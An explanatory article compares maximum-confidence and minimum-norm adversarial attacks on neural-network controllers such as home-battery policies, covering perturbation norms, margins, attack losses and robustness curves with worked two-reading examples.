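# Maximum-confidence and minimum-norm adversarial attacks on neural-network controllers

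## Neural-network controllers and changes to what they observe

A neural-network controller is a trained network that reads sensor values and picks an action for a system such as a home battery, a robot arm or a car. An adversarial attack on the controller is a deliberate, usually small change to its inputs that makes it take a different action. Engineers use these attacks to test controllers, and there are two families of them. Maximum-confidence attacks aim to cause as much damage as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that alters the output.

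Researchers first reported adversarial examples, as the altered inputs are usually called, in image classifiers in 2013. By 2017, they had extended the idea to game-playing controllers. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a delivery vehicle's energy controller, which does not take images as input.

### A battery that acts once an hour

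A neural-network controller, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a network that maps an observation to an action at each time step. For example, a controller in a house with solar panels and a battery might set how much to charge or discharge the battery each hour. Its observation consists of the numbers it receives, such as the electricity price, the household load and the battery's current charge. Its action is the amount to charge or discharge.

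In CityLearn, an open-source simulator of buildings and their energy equipment, the controller receives an observation, returns an action, and then receives the next observation, which the action has helped to shape (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024, *CityLearn v2*). During training, the simulator also returns a reward, a number that scores the action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In one of the paper's runs, with energy cost as the objective, the controller learned to charge in off-peak hours and discharge mainly at peak, without anyone programming that strategy.

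Simpler controllers can do the same job. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) shows three common machine-learning models that all follow one rule: charge at 1 kW when the solar sensor detects sunlight, otherwise discharge at 1 kW. It is easy to see which false reading would flip that rule. By contrast, the battery controller trained for a single building in *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024) takes 31 numbers (six for the time and date, 17 for the weather, eight for the building) and passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units, with more than 70,000 weights before the output layer. No one can find the damaging readings by inspecting a network of that size, so a tester has to search for them.

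Broda-Milian's main controller has discrete actions. Its network outputs a score, or logit, for each permitted level of charging or discharging, and the controller takes the level with the highest score. An action of 0.25 charges the battery by a quarter of its capacity over the next hour, and −0.10 discharges it by a tenth. In a controller with continuous actions, the network outputs the amount directly instead of scores, as any number between −1 and 1.

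When a reading is disturbed, a discrete controller's scores can change considerably without affecting the action, which changes abruptly only when a different score becomes the highest. In a continuous controller, almost any disturbance changes the action slightly, so knowing that the action changed provides hardly any information. Attack software was developed around image classifiers, which also pick the highest of several scores, so it works on discrete controllers with little adaptation.

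Some controllers choose their action at random, using probabilities output by the network. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) handles these by treating the most probable action as the correct one. This is a working assumption, because there is no true label for what a battery should do at four in the afternoon, as there is for an image. The tester can normally compare the controller's action only with the one it chooses when undisturbed.

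### The size of a change

A perturbation δ is the change that an attack adds to an observation x, so the controller receives x + δ. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the state of the environment from the observation of it. An observation attack changes only the observation. For example, a false charge reading does not change how much energy is in the battery. The physical harm comes afterwards, when the controller acts on the false reading.

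A norm measures the size of a perturbation by turning a list of changes into a single number. Four norms are in common use. For example, if an attack on three readings raises the first by 0.03, lowers the second by 0.04 and leaves the third unchanged, then δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.03, −0.04, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | the number of readings that change | 2 |
| l1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 |
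| l2 | the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) | 0.05 |
| l∞ | the largest single change | 0.04 |

(Strictly, l0 is a count and fails one of the conditions for a norm, but the name has stuck.)

The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the tester allows, so every permitted perturbation δ satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the stated norm. The norm determines what kind of tampering the test covers. An l∞ budget lets every reading move slightly at once. An l1 budget lets the attack concentrate the whole change on one or two readings, and an l0 budget caps how many readings it may touch without limiting how far each one moves. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest l0 for inputs that are either on or off, where a change of 0.04 has no meaning. The norm a source used is worth checking, because the names are sometimes confused. One passage of Broda-Milian's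 thesis, for example, describes l1 as the number of perturbed features, which is l0.

A perturbation budget means little unless its norm is given. For an observation of 31 readings, an l∞ budget of 0.07 permits a perturbation whose l2 size is 0.07 × √31, about 0.39, and whose l1 size is 2.17. When Huang and colleagues compared norms on the same controllers, they therefore set the l2 budget to ε√d and the l1 budget to εd for an observation of d numbers, so that each matched the size of a change of ε in every input. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing controllers, uses l∞ for discrete actions and l2 for continuous ones, so the same ε allows perturbations of different sizes in the two settings. On an eight-number observation, changing every reading by 0.05 exactly meets an l∞ budget of 0.05 but is nearly three times an l2 budget of 0.05.

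Units also matter, because sensor readings come in degrees, kilowatt-hours and dollars. The usual remedy is to normalise each reading so that its lowest recorded value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Broda-Milian converts the attack budgets back to the original units so that an engineer can judge them. An l∞ budget of 0.07 allows a shift of 7 percentage points in the battery's charge, 1.86 °C in outdoor temperature and 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in price. The conversion also revealed that the simulator had scaled solar generation badly. That reading never rose above 0.004, so a budget of 0.07 allowed a change about 17 times larger than its highest value.

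*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead sets the bound in raw sensor units, before any normalisation inside the controller. The drawback is that each bound applies only to its own environment.

Norm bounds are a crude model of tampering, because someone who controls a sensor can replace its reading outright, however large the change. Carlini and colleagues concede that such bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under a small bounded change will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing the bounded test, however, does not show that the controller would survive a larger or differently shaped change.

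### Margin and gradient

The margin measures how close a discrete controller is to changing its action. It is the score of the originally chosen action minus the highest score of any other action. If "charge 10%" scores 2.1, "do nothing" 1.8 and "discharge 10%" 0.4, the controller charges and the margin is 0.3. An attack that pushes the margin below zero changes the action. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this difference as the quantity an attack tries to change. Margins from different networks are not directly comparable, because multiplying every score in a network by ten makes its margins ten times larger without changing its choices.

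Most attacks lower the margin by following the gradient of a loss, which is any number the attack tries to raise, such as the negative of the margin. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per reading, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that reading increases and the others stay fixed. An attack computes this gradient while holding the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute the whole input gradient, regardless of the number of readings.

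The gradient has to come from the action scores because the gradient of the chosen action is zero almost everywhere. A slight change to a reading almost never changes which action scores highest. Huang and colleagues had this problem with a controller that always takes its top-scoring action. They converted its scores into probabilities to compute the attack and left the controller unchanged.

With the margin and its gradient in hand, a tester can make a quick estimate before running any attack. Under an l∞ budget each reading can move by up to ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. If the margin behaved like a straight line, the lowest value within reach would be

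m − ε‖∇m‖₁,

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin and ‖∇m‖₁ the sum of its absolute entries. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use this formula to pick out the training images that lie closest to a change of label. It costs one gradient, and it is only as good as the straight-line assumption.

### What the tester can read and what the attack may alter

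Computing an input gradient requires the network's weights. Under the white-box assumption, the tester can read the architecture and every weight and can change the observation, but cannot change the network. A black-box attacker cannot read the architecture or weights and must rely on queries or a substitute model.

The white-box assumption is true for engineers who test their own controllers. It also has a security rationale, which Carlini and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs' 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. Weights can also leak, and Broda-Milian and colleagues list a compromised back-up server, a compromised employee and low-level access to the host machine as ways to obtain a battery controller's weights without taking over the whole system. They call the white-box result the risk ceiling, meaning the most harm that a designer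 accepts by installing the controller.

A third reason, which applies even without an attacker, is that random testing is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A search that uses the gradient is directed toward the failures. They add that robustness to white-box attack implies robustness to black-box attack, but not the reverse. The implication holds for the strongest attack that white-box access permits, but a tester has only run a particular attack, which may have searched poorly.

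Even an attacker with white-box access has to keep the readings physically possible. Each reading is normalised to between 0 and 1, so x + δ must stay in that range even if the budget would allow a larger change. The attack library that Broda-Milian used sometimes produced values outside the range, and an observation with negative sunlight reveals the attack at once. Forcing every reading back into range cut the damage to the controller's performance by more than a third, so a test that skips this step can overstate the danger considerably. Some inputs need tighter limits than a simple range. Broda-Milian's controller receives the time as sines and cosines, and an attack that changes a sine without its cosine produces a pair that matches no hour of the day. Broda-Milian's stealthiest attack did not change the time inputs.

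### A controller with two readings

A network with 31 inputs is too large to follow by hand, but a controller with two normalised readings and two actions is small enough to check every step of an attack with pencil and paper. Both readings stand at 0.5. An attack changes the first by a and the second by b, and the margin of the original action is then

m = 0.3 − a − 0.5b + 8ab.

The margin m is 0.3 with no change, and the action changes when m falls below 0. Each reading must stay between 0 and 1, so a and b must each lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

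| Change (a, b) | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.30 | original |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.20 | original |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.25 | original |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.23 | original |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.17 | original |
| (0.4, 0) | −0.10 | changed |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.05 | original |

The last row shows the effect of the range limit. Raising only the second reading steadily lowers the margin, but the margin would reach zero only at b = 0.6, which would require a reading of 1.1, outside the possible range.

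The example deliberately includes the awkward term 8ab, which makes the gradient of the margin, (−1 + 8b, −0.5 + 8a), change with the readings. At the starting point the gradient is (−1, −0.5), so raising either reading lowers the margin, and the first reading has twice the effect of the second. At (0.1, 0.1) the gradient is (−0.2, 0.3), so raising the second reading now increases the margin.

Jung and Szyller's estimate of the lowest margin is 0.3 − 1.5ε here, where ε is the l∞ budget. For a budget of 0.02 it predicts 0.27, close to the 0.273 obtained by raising both readings by 0.02. For a budget of 0.1 it predicts 0.15, but raising both readings by 0.1 only lowers the margin to 0.23. The lowest margin within that budget is 0.17, at (0.1, −0.1), where the second reading has moved opposite to the direction given by the starting gradient.

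## Choosing the question: most damage within a bound, or smallest change that alters the output

A maximum-confidence attack looks for the lowest margin within a budget of 0.1 (0.17 in the last example). A minimum-norm attack on the same controller would look for the smallest change that flips the action. Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) use the same two names in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*. They say the two types differ by design, because the inventors of maximum-confidence attacks wanted effective attacks and cared less about keeping the change small.

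### The two problems in symbols

A maximum-confidence attack tries to solve

maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Here x is the observation, δ the perturbation, L the loss and ε the budget in the stated norm. The last condition keeps every normalised reading within its range. When the loss is the negative of the margin, the attack continues past a margin of zero until the new action leads by as much as the budget allows, which is why it is called "maximum confidence".

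A minimum-norm attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where m(x + δ) is the margin of the original action after the perturbation. There is no ε in this problem, because the size of the change is now the answer. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat the two problems as opposite ends of one trade-off, since pushing the margin lower generally takes a larger perturbation. They also note that gradient descent cannot handle the bare condition "the output must change", which has no useful gradient. Writing the condition with the margin gets round this.

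The minimum-norm problem needs an adjustment for continuous actions, where the smallest perturbation that alters the action is practically zero. Schott and colleagues therefore require the controller's output to change by at least a set threshold. They also call this threshold ε, so ε in their minimum-norm formula refers to the output, not the perturbation budget.

### When the margin is a straight line

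Both problems have exact answers if the margin is linear. Dropping the 8ab term from the two-reading controller leaves

m = 0.3 − a − 0.5b.

Under an l∞ budget of ε, the best attack raises both readings by ε, which lowers the margin to 0.3 − 1.5ε. The lowest margin is 0.15 at ε = 0.1, so the controller keeps its action, and −0.15 at ε = 0.3, so the action changes. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, which is the smallest l∞ change that brings the controller to the point of switching.

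The answer depends on the norm, and so does the perturbation that achieves it:

| Norm | Smallest perturbation (a, b) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3/(1 + 0.5) = 0.2 |
| l2 | (0.24, 0.12) | 0.3/√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.27 |
| l1 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3/1 = 0.3 |

(Each of these brings the margin exactly to zero, so the action changes with anything slightly larger.)

The general formula takes two steps. A linear margin changes by ∇m · δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that reading. Hölder's inequality limits how negative this sum can get:

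∇m · δ ≥ −‖δ‖ₚ ‖∇m‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Some perturbation always attains the limit, so the lowest margin within the budget is m − ε‖∇m‖_q. Setting that to zero gives the smallest distance:

ε* = m / ‖∇m‖_q.

The norm with subscript q is called the dual norm. The l∞ and l1 norms are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual. The smallest l∞ distance therefore depends on every gradient entry, while the smallest l1 distance depends only on the entry with the largest absolute value. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) uses the same identity for the largest change within a given distance, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the distance formula for linear classifiers. Jung and Szyller's estimate of the lowest margin is the l∞ case.

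The formula does not account for the range of the readings. If an attack can alter only the second reading, which cannot rise far enough to change the action, the minimum-norm problem has no solution.

The formula can also give too large or too small a distance once the margin curves. With the 8ab term restored, the gradient at the starting point is the same, so the formula still gives 0.2. But the perturbation (0.2, 0.2) now raises the margin from 0.3 to 0.32. The true smallest l∞ change is about 0.165, achieved by raising the first reading and lowering the second. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula only as a running estimate of the distance to the boundary, and recomputes it as the search moves.

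### Converting one answer into the other

Suppose a tester has run a minimum-norm attack on N observations and recorded the distance dᵢ for each. The robustness curve follows directly:

ρ(ε) = (number of observations with dᵢ > ε) / N.

The curve shows the share of observations whose action the attack fails to change within budget ε. Suppose five observations have distances 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.165 and 0.30. At a budget of 0.07, three keep their action, so the curve is at 60%. It is at 20% at a budget of 0.2, and at zero from 0.30 onwards. Carlini and colleagues point out that the curve can be drawn without further attacks, by sorting the distances and moving a threshold along them.

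This curve is also called a security evaluation curve or a robustness–perturbation curve. An image classifier's curve starts below 100%, at its accuracy on undisturbed images, while a controller's starts at 100% because its actions are compared with its own undisturbed actions. The distances are commonly summarized by their median (0.08 in the example), which is the budget at which about half the actions change, and their mean (0.123), which equals the area under the curve.

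The distances don't show how far below zero the margin could go. An observation with a distance of 0.05 counts as changed at a budget of 0.07, but the record doesn't show whether the new action would lead by a little or a lot. A tester who needs to know that has to run a maximum-confidence attack at 0.07.

The conversion in the other direction takes repeated runs. Cinà and colleagues start a fixed-budget attack at a small ε and double it after each failure (or halve it after each success) until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds. They then bisect: they try the midpoint and keep whichever half still contains the switch. On the linear controller, starting from 0.03, the search goes like this:

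| Run | Budget | Lowest margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.255 | original |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.21 | original |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | original |
| 4 | 0.24 | −0.06 | changed |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.03 | original |
| 6 | 0.21 | −0.015 | changed |
| 7 | 0.195 | 0.0075 | original |
| 8 | 0.2025 | −0.00375 | changed |

After eight runs, the smallest distance must lie between 0.195 and 0.2025, and each further run halves that range. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this kind of binary search to plot fixed-budget attacks on the same curves as minimum-norm attacks. The search must run separately for each observation because each has its own smallest distance.

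Bisection relies on the assumption that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. A real attack may succeed at 0.10 but fail at 0.12, and the search can then discard the half that contains the answer. A sensible precaution is to keep the smallest successful perturbation from any run and report its measured size, which may be smaller than the budget that produced it.

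### Why both results are upper bounds

Finding a perturbation of size 0.05 that changes the action proves that the controller fails at 0.05. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence of robustness, since it may have missed one. Imperfect attacks can therefore overestimate a controller's robustness but not underestimate it.

The two-reading controller with its 8ab term shows how this happens for each kind of attack. Under an l∞ budget of 0.2, an attack that takes a single step in the direction of the starting gradient lands on (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is 0.32, so the tester records a pass. But the perturbation (0.2, −0.2) is within the same budget and has a margin of −0.12. A minimum-norm search that moves only the first reading has to raise it by 0.3 to change the action, nearly twice the true distance of 0.165.

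So a measured robustness curve is never below the true curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this to save computation when comparing classifiers. They evaluate an established model with 12,000 queries per image (counting forward and backward passes separately) and a candidate with only 4,000. If the candidate's measured curve is already below the established model's, they reject the candidate, because more searching could only lower its curve. This shows that the candidate's true curve is below the established model's measured curve. It doesn't strictly prove that the candidate is less robust, because the established model's measured curve is also an upper bound.

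A minimum-norm attack can also succeed on every observation and still be a bad attack, because its success shows almost nothing about how much change was necessary. The attack has no limit on the size of its changes, and Carlini and colleagues note that without a limit any attack should eventually reach 100% success, if only by swapping the input for one that already gives a different output. For a battery controller, this would mean overwriting a midday observation with a midnight one.

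DeepFool, an early minimum-norm attack, can succeed on nearly every input without finding the smallest change. Cinà and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and one implementation succeeded on 98.6% of inputs under l2 and 98.3% under l∞. They also compared each attack's robustness curve with the best curve from all the attacks in the benchmark combined, where a score of 100 means that the attack always matched the smallest known change. DeepFool scored 40.6 under l2 and 46.8 under l∞. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attribute this weakness to DeepFool's design, which aims to reach the boundary quickly and has no step that pulls the result back towards the original input.

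For attacks without a bound, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance rather than the success rate. When a search fails, Pintor and colleagues record the distance as infinite. Dropping the failures would make the controller look weaker than the attack showed it to be, because the median would cover only the observations where the search succeeded.

### The argument over which question to ask

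Pintor and colleagues argue for minimum-norm attacks mainly because one set of distances gives the result at every budget. This is useful because researchers often have no good reason for the budget they choose. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 robustness papers from three major machine-learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already proposed replacing such single-point measurements with a curve covering a range of budgets.

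Scionis and colleagues show how much the choice of budget can matter. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them trained to resist attack, at a range of l2 budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, all ten classifiers moved by at least two places under l∞. The rankings were sometimes more stable than these figures suggest, since under l∞ they saw only one pair of classifiers swap order beyond the standard budget. The curve also does not settle which norm to use. The CIFAR-10 classifier that ranked first under l∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

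For a controller, the individual distances may be more useful than the curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) interprets a minimum-norm attack on a trained policy as measuring the distance to the boundary beyond which the policy takes a non-optimal action. Unlike a pass or fail at one budget, these distances let an engineer rank the hours of the year and look at what those closest to the boundary have in common, such as a price near the level at which the battery switches from charging to discharging.

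Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, make the case for a fixed bound. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, and trace it to history. The researchers who popularised the term in 2013 wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would fool one. Biggio's own group came from spam and malware detection, where an attacker has some room to manipulate the input and no reason to leave any of it unused. On this view, minimal perturbations measure sensitivity, while a security assessment needs the worst outcome within the attacker's reach. It can then support a statement of the form "if the change stays below ε, performance drops by no more than a certain amount". (An attack alone can only suggest such a limit, for the reasons above.)

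I find it hard to see this as a disagreement about curves.

Biggio and Roli also recommend drawing such a curve, by repeating the maximum-confidence attack at increasing budgets. In one of their examples, the vision system of a humanoid robot rejects inputs that look unlike its training data. This defence helped against small perturbations but not larger ones, which a test at one small budget would have missed. Both men also co-wrote the paper by Pintor and colleagues. The two approaches differ mainly over what the attack should do once it has changed the output.

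A minimum-norm attack stops at the boundary, so a little noise can undo it. Raising both readings of the linear controller by 0.201 gives a margin of −0.0015, and noise that lowers the first reading by only 0.002 restores the original action. With a budget of 0.3, a maximum-confidence attack reaches a margin of −0.15, and the changed action survives noise that small. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the battery would therefore use the whole budget.

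The evidence is mixed on which kind of attack performs better at a fixed budget. Pintor and colleagues compared their minimum-norm attack with projected gradient descent, a basic iterative maximum-confidence attack, on two ImageNet classifiers under three norms. At the chosen budgets, the minimum-norm attack succeeded more often in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. The widest gap was 39.8% against 30.4%.

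Scionis and colleagues compared minimum-norm attacks with a stronger baseline, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence at one perturbation budget. They combined several minimum-norm attacks, allowed them 12,000 queries per image, and tested both approaches on 13 classifiers at AutoAttack's usual budgets. The combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers under l2 and on ten under l1, but on only five under l∞, where it was behind by 0.2 percentage points on average. For a tester checking a single l∞ tolerance, the choice between AutoAttack and good minimum-norm attacks therefore makes little difference.

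When the sensor tolerance is known, a fixed bound is the more direct test. On the normalised scale of Broda-Milian's battery controller, a thermometer accurate to 0.5 °C has a tolerance of about 0.019, and a charge gauge accurate to 2 percentage points has a tolerance of 0.02. An l∞ bound of 0.02 suits both, and the test shows whether the attack can change the controller's action while the sensors stay within specification.

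The same budget would also let the attack move the electricity price by about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, although a price that arrives as a digital message has no measurement error. If the test covers only sensor error, the price should stay fixed. Biggio and Roli hold an input fixed by setting its lower and upper limits to its current value.

The tester can also divide each reading's change by that reading's tolerance before taking the l∞ norm. A budget of 1 then lets each sensor err by up to its tolerance, and a minimum-norm distance of 1.6 means the attack needed an error of 1.6 times the tolerance on at least one sensor. If an ageing thermometer and gauge both drift to twice their rated error, the tester can compare the existing distances with 2 instead of 1, without running the attack again.

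## Choosing the loss: what counts as a changed output in a controller

After setting a budget, a tester must still choose a loss for the attack to maximize. The examples so far have used the negative of the margin. Many attacks instead use cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and on some networks the choice of loss determines whether the attack finds a failure. Controllers add a problem that image classifiers mostly don't have, because an attack can change the action at almost every time step and still do little damage.

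### Three losses built on the action scores

Write zᵢ for the score of action i, and y for the action that the undisturbed controller chooses. The network's probability for action i is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Three losses are in common use:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y |
| Margin loss | r − z_y |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | (r − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) |

Here r is the highest score among the other actions, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. The margin loss is the negative of the margin. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the DLR in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

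The three losses respond differently when a network's scores are large. The example controller scores "charge 10%" at 2.1, "do nothing" at 1.8 and "discharge 10%" at 0.4. Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change its choices.

| Factor | Probability of original action | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.3 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.049 | −3 | −0.18 |
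| 100 | 1 − 9×10⁻¹⁴ | 9×10⁻¹⁴ | −30 | −0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1 − 5×10⁻¹³¹ | 5×10⁻¹³¹ | −300 | −0.18 |

The gradient of cross-entropy shows why this matters. Because the probabilities of the other actions add up to 1 − p_y, it can be written as

∇CE = Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over every action i other than y.

Each alternative action contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. When the network is nearly certain of one action, the probabilities of the others are all close to zero. In the last row they are far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent (about 10⁻⁴⁵), so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

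Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with very large scores. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with cross-entropy, but almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack was ineffective and the classifier looked robust. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, gave a much more accurate result.

The same thing could easily happen with a controller. If the controller was trained by Q-learning, its scores estimate future reward, so their size depends on the units of the reward. Counting costs in cents instead of dollars makes the scores 100 times larger.

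The margin loss avoids the vanishing weights because its gradient is ∇r − ∇z_y. It is also positive exactly when the action has changed. But it still grows with the scores, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle cause problems for this loss too. The DLR removes this dependence by dividing one difference of scores by another.

The DLR can change even when the margin doesn't. In the example, lowering the score of "discharge 10%" from 0.4 to −2 raises the DLR from −0.18 to −0.07, although the margin is still 0.3. The DLR also needs at least three scores, so it can't be used on a controller that only chooses between charging and discharging.

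Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with each loss on 43 classifiers trained to resist l∞ attacks. On average, 54.00% of inputs survived with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR. On individual classifiers, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than the DLR and never more than 5% better. Under l2, the choice of loss made little difference.

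Low confidence can also weaken an attack. *Exploring misclassifications of robust neural networks to enhance adversarial attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2023) examined 21 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found four whose robustness was hard to measure. Two were unusually confident, and the other two never gave any label a probability above 0.51. For all four, PGD with cross-entropy and stronger attacks gave results more than 7% apart. The paper's own attack, Jitter, rescales the scores to a fixed range and adds noise to the output so that it tries a wider variety of wrong labels. It beat the earlier attacks on all 30 classifiers in the paper's benchmark, by up to 11.8 percentage points.

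### When a higher loss leaves the output unchanged

Cross-entropy has another defect, which rescaling does not cure. It depends only on the probability of the original label, and that probability can fall a long way without any other label overtaking it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, call the results "high-loss non-adversarial examples". They give a case with two perturbed versions of one image, whose correct label is 4:

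| Cross-entropy | Probability of label 4 | Highest other probability | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.196 | 30.25% | 20.24% (label 6) | 0.402 | unchanged |
| 1.057 | 34.74% | 57.45% (label 6) | −0.503 | changed |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the perturbation in the top row, which fails. That perturbation spreads the probability taken from label 4 over nine other labels, while the one in the bottom row moves most of it to label 6. Using the margin as the loss correctly ranks the bottom perturbation first.

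An original label with a probability above 1/2 is always the most probable label, and one with a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of labels, never is. So a cross-entropy below log 2 (0.69) always means the attack has failed, and one above log K always means it has succeeded, but a value in between can mean either. This uncertain range is 0.69 to 2.30 with ten labels and 0.69 to 3.00 with 20 actions. With two actions it disappears, and the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin loss point in the same direction.

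PGD sometimes fails to change a classifier's output even though it reaches a higher cross-entropy than an attack that succeeds. Liu and colleagues put the incidence at 1.5–3%. They trained six CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist attack and looked for images on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. The three classifiers with detailed results had between 173 and 215 such images, depending on the classifier and the other attack. On these images, PGD's cross-entropy was higher on average than the successful attack's, but it may not have been higher on every image, so the true incidence may be somewhat lower.

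Their remedy is an attack called Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), published in May 2026. It aims to maximise P_τ − P_y, where P_y is the probability of the original label and P_τ the highest probability of any other. Raising this difference directly tends to get stuck in local optima, so SDM works in stages, each starting from the previous stage's result. The first stage simply lowers P_y. Each later stage uses a loss called the directional probability difference ratio. While the attack has not yet succeeded, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this ratio simplifies to

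(P_τ − P_y) / (P_τ − Pₙ),

where Pₙ is the nth-highest probability and n is the number of the stage. The numerator is negative, so the ratio rises when P_τ gains on P_y or when Pₙ falls. Stage 3 therefore pushes down the third-highest probability, stage 4 the fourth, and so on, which leaves more probability for the strongest alternative. Of the images where PGD had failed and another attack had succeeded, SDM failed on only 16 to 20 per comparison.

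SDM also had a higher average success rate overall. With an l∞ budget of 8/255 and 500 steps per attack, it beat PGD by 5.0 to 5.5 percentage points and Auto-PGD by 4.2 to 4.5 points on one network design, across three image collections. On six larger ImageNet models, its average lead fell to 1.7 points over PGD and 1.2 points over Auto-PGD. The paper describes SDM as the strongest attack at every budget, but in its results Auto-PGD is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards (92.93% against 92.63% at 16/255).

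The baselines were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. None of them was a conjugate-gradient attack, so the results don't show whether SDM would beat Auto Conjugate Gradient, which Broda-Milian and colleagues ran on their battery controller. Some of the gain over PGD also doesn't require the staged search. On one classifier, PGD succeeded on 48.47% of images, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no staged search, on 53.70%, and SDM on 54.43%.

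SDM also has the vanishing-gradient problem. The gradient of its first-stage loss, −P_y, is P_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, so the first stage stalls on an overconfident network just as PGD does. If a controller's scores are very large, the tester should rescale them before running any of these attacks.

### Untargeted, targeted and grouped aims

All of these losses are untargeted, so any change of action counts as success. That is often reasonable for image labels, because one wrong label is usually as bad as another. But a battery controller that charges by 15% instead of 10% has made a very small mistake. Broda-Milian and colleagues compare this to steering, where a larger error in the wheel's position takes the car further off course. On their battery controller, untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the actions with little effect on electricity use.

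A targeted attack is meant to make the controller take one particular action t, such as full discharge. The usual loss is z_t − z_y, the score of t minus the score of the original action y, or a scaled version of it. A positive value shows only that t scores higher than y, and a third action may score higher than both. The loss should instead compare z_t with the highest score among all the other actions, so that a positive value means the controller takes t.

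Broda-Milian and colleagues propose an aim between these two. Their grouped loss, with the sign turned round so that the attack raises it, is

max over i in G of zᵢ, minus z_y,

where G is a set of actions that would all do harm. When the controller is about to charge, G contains every discharge action, and vice versa.

Suppose that the example controller has a fourth action, "discharge 25%", with a score of −0.5:

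| Aim | Action that must overtake "charge 10%" | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | do nothing | 0.3 |
| Grouped: any discharge | discharge 10% | 1.7 |
| Targeted: discharge 25% | discharge 25% | 2.6 |

Every perturbation that makes the controller discharge 25% also makes it discharge, and every perturbation that makes it discharge also changes its action. The smallest perturbation that achieves the grouped aim, any discharge, is therefore at least as large as the smallest untargeted perturbation and no larger than the smallest perturbation that achieves a specific target in the group.

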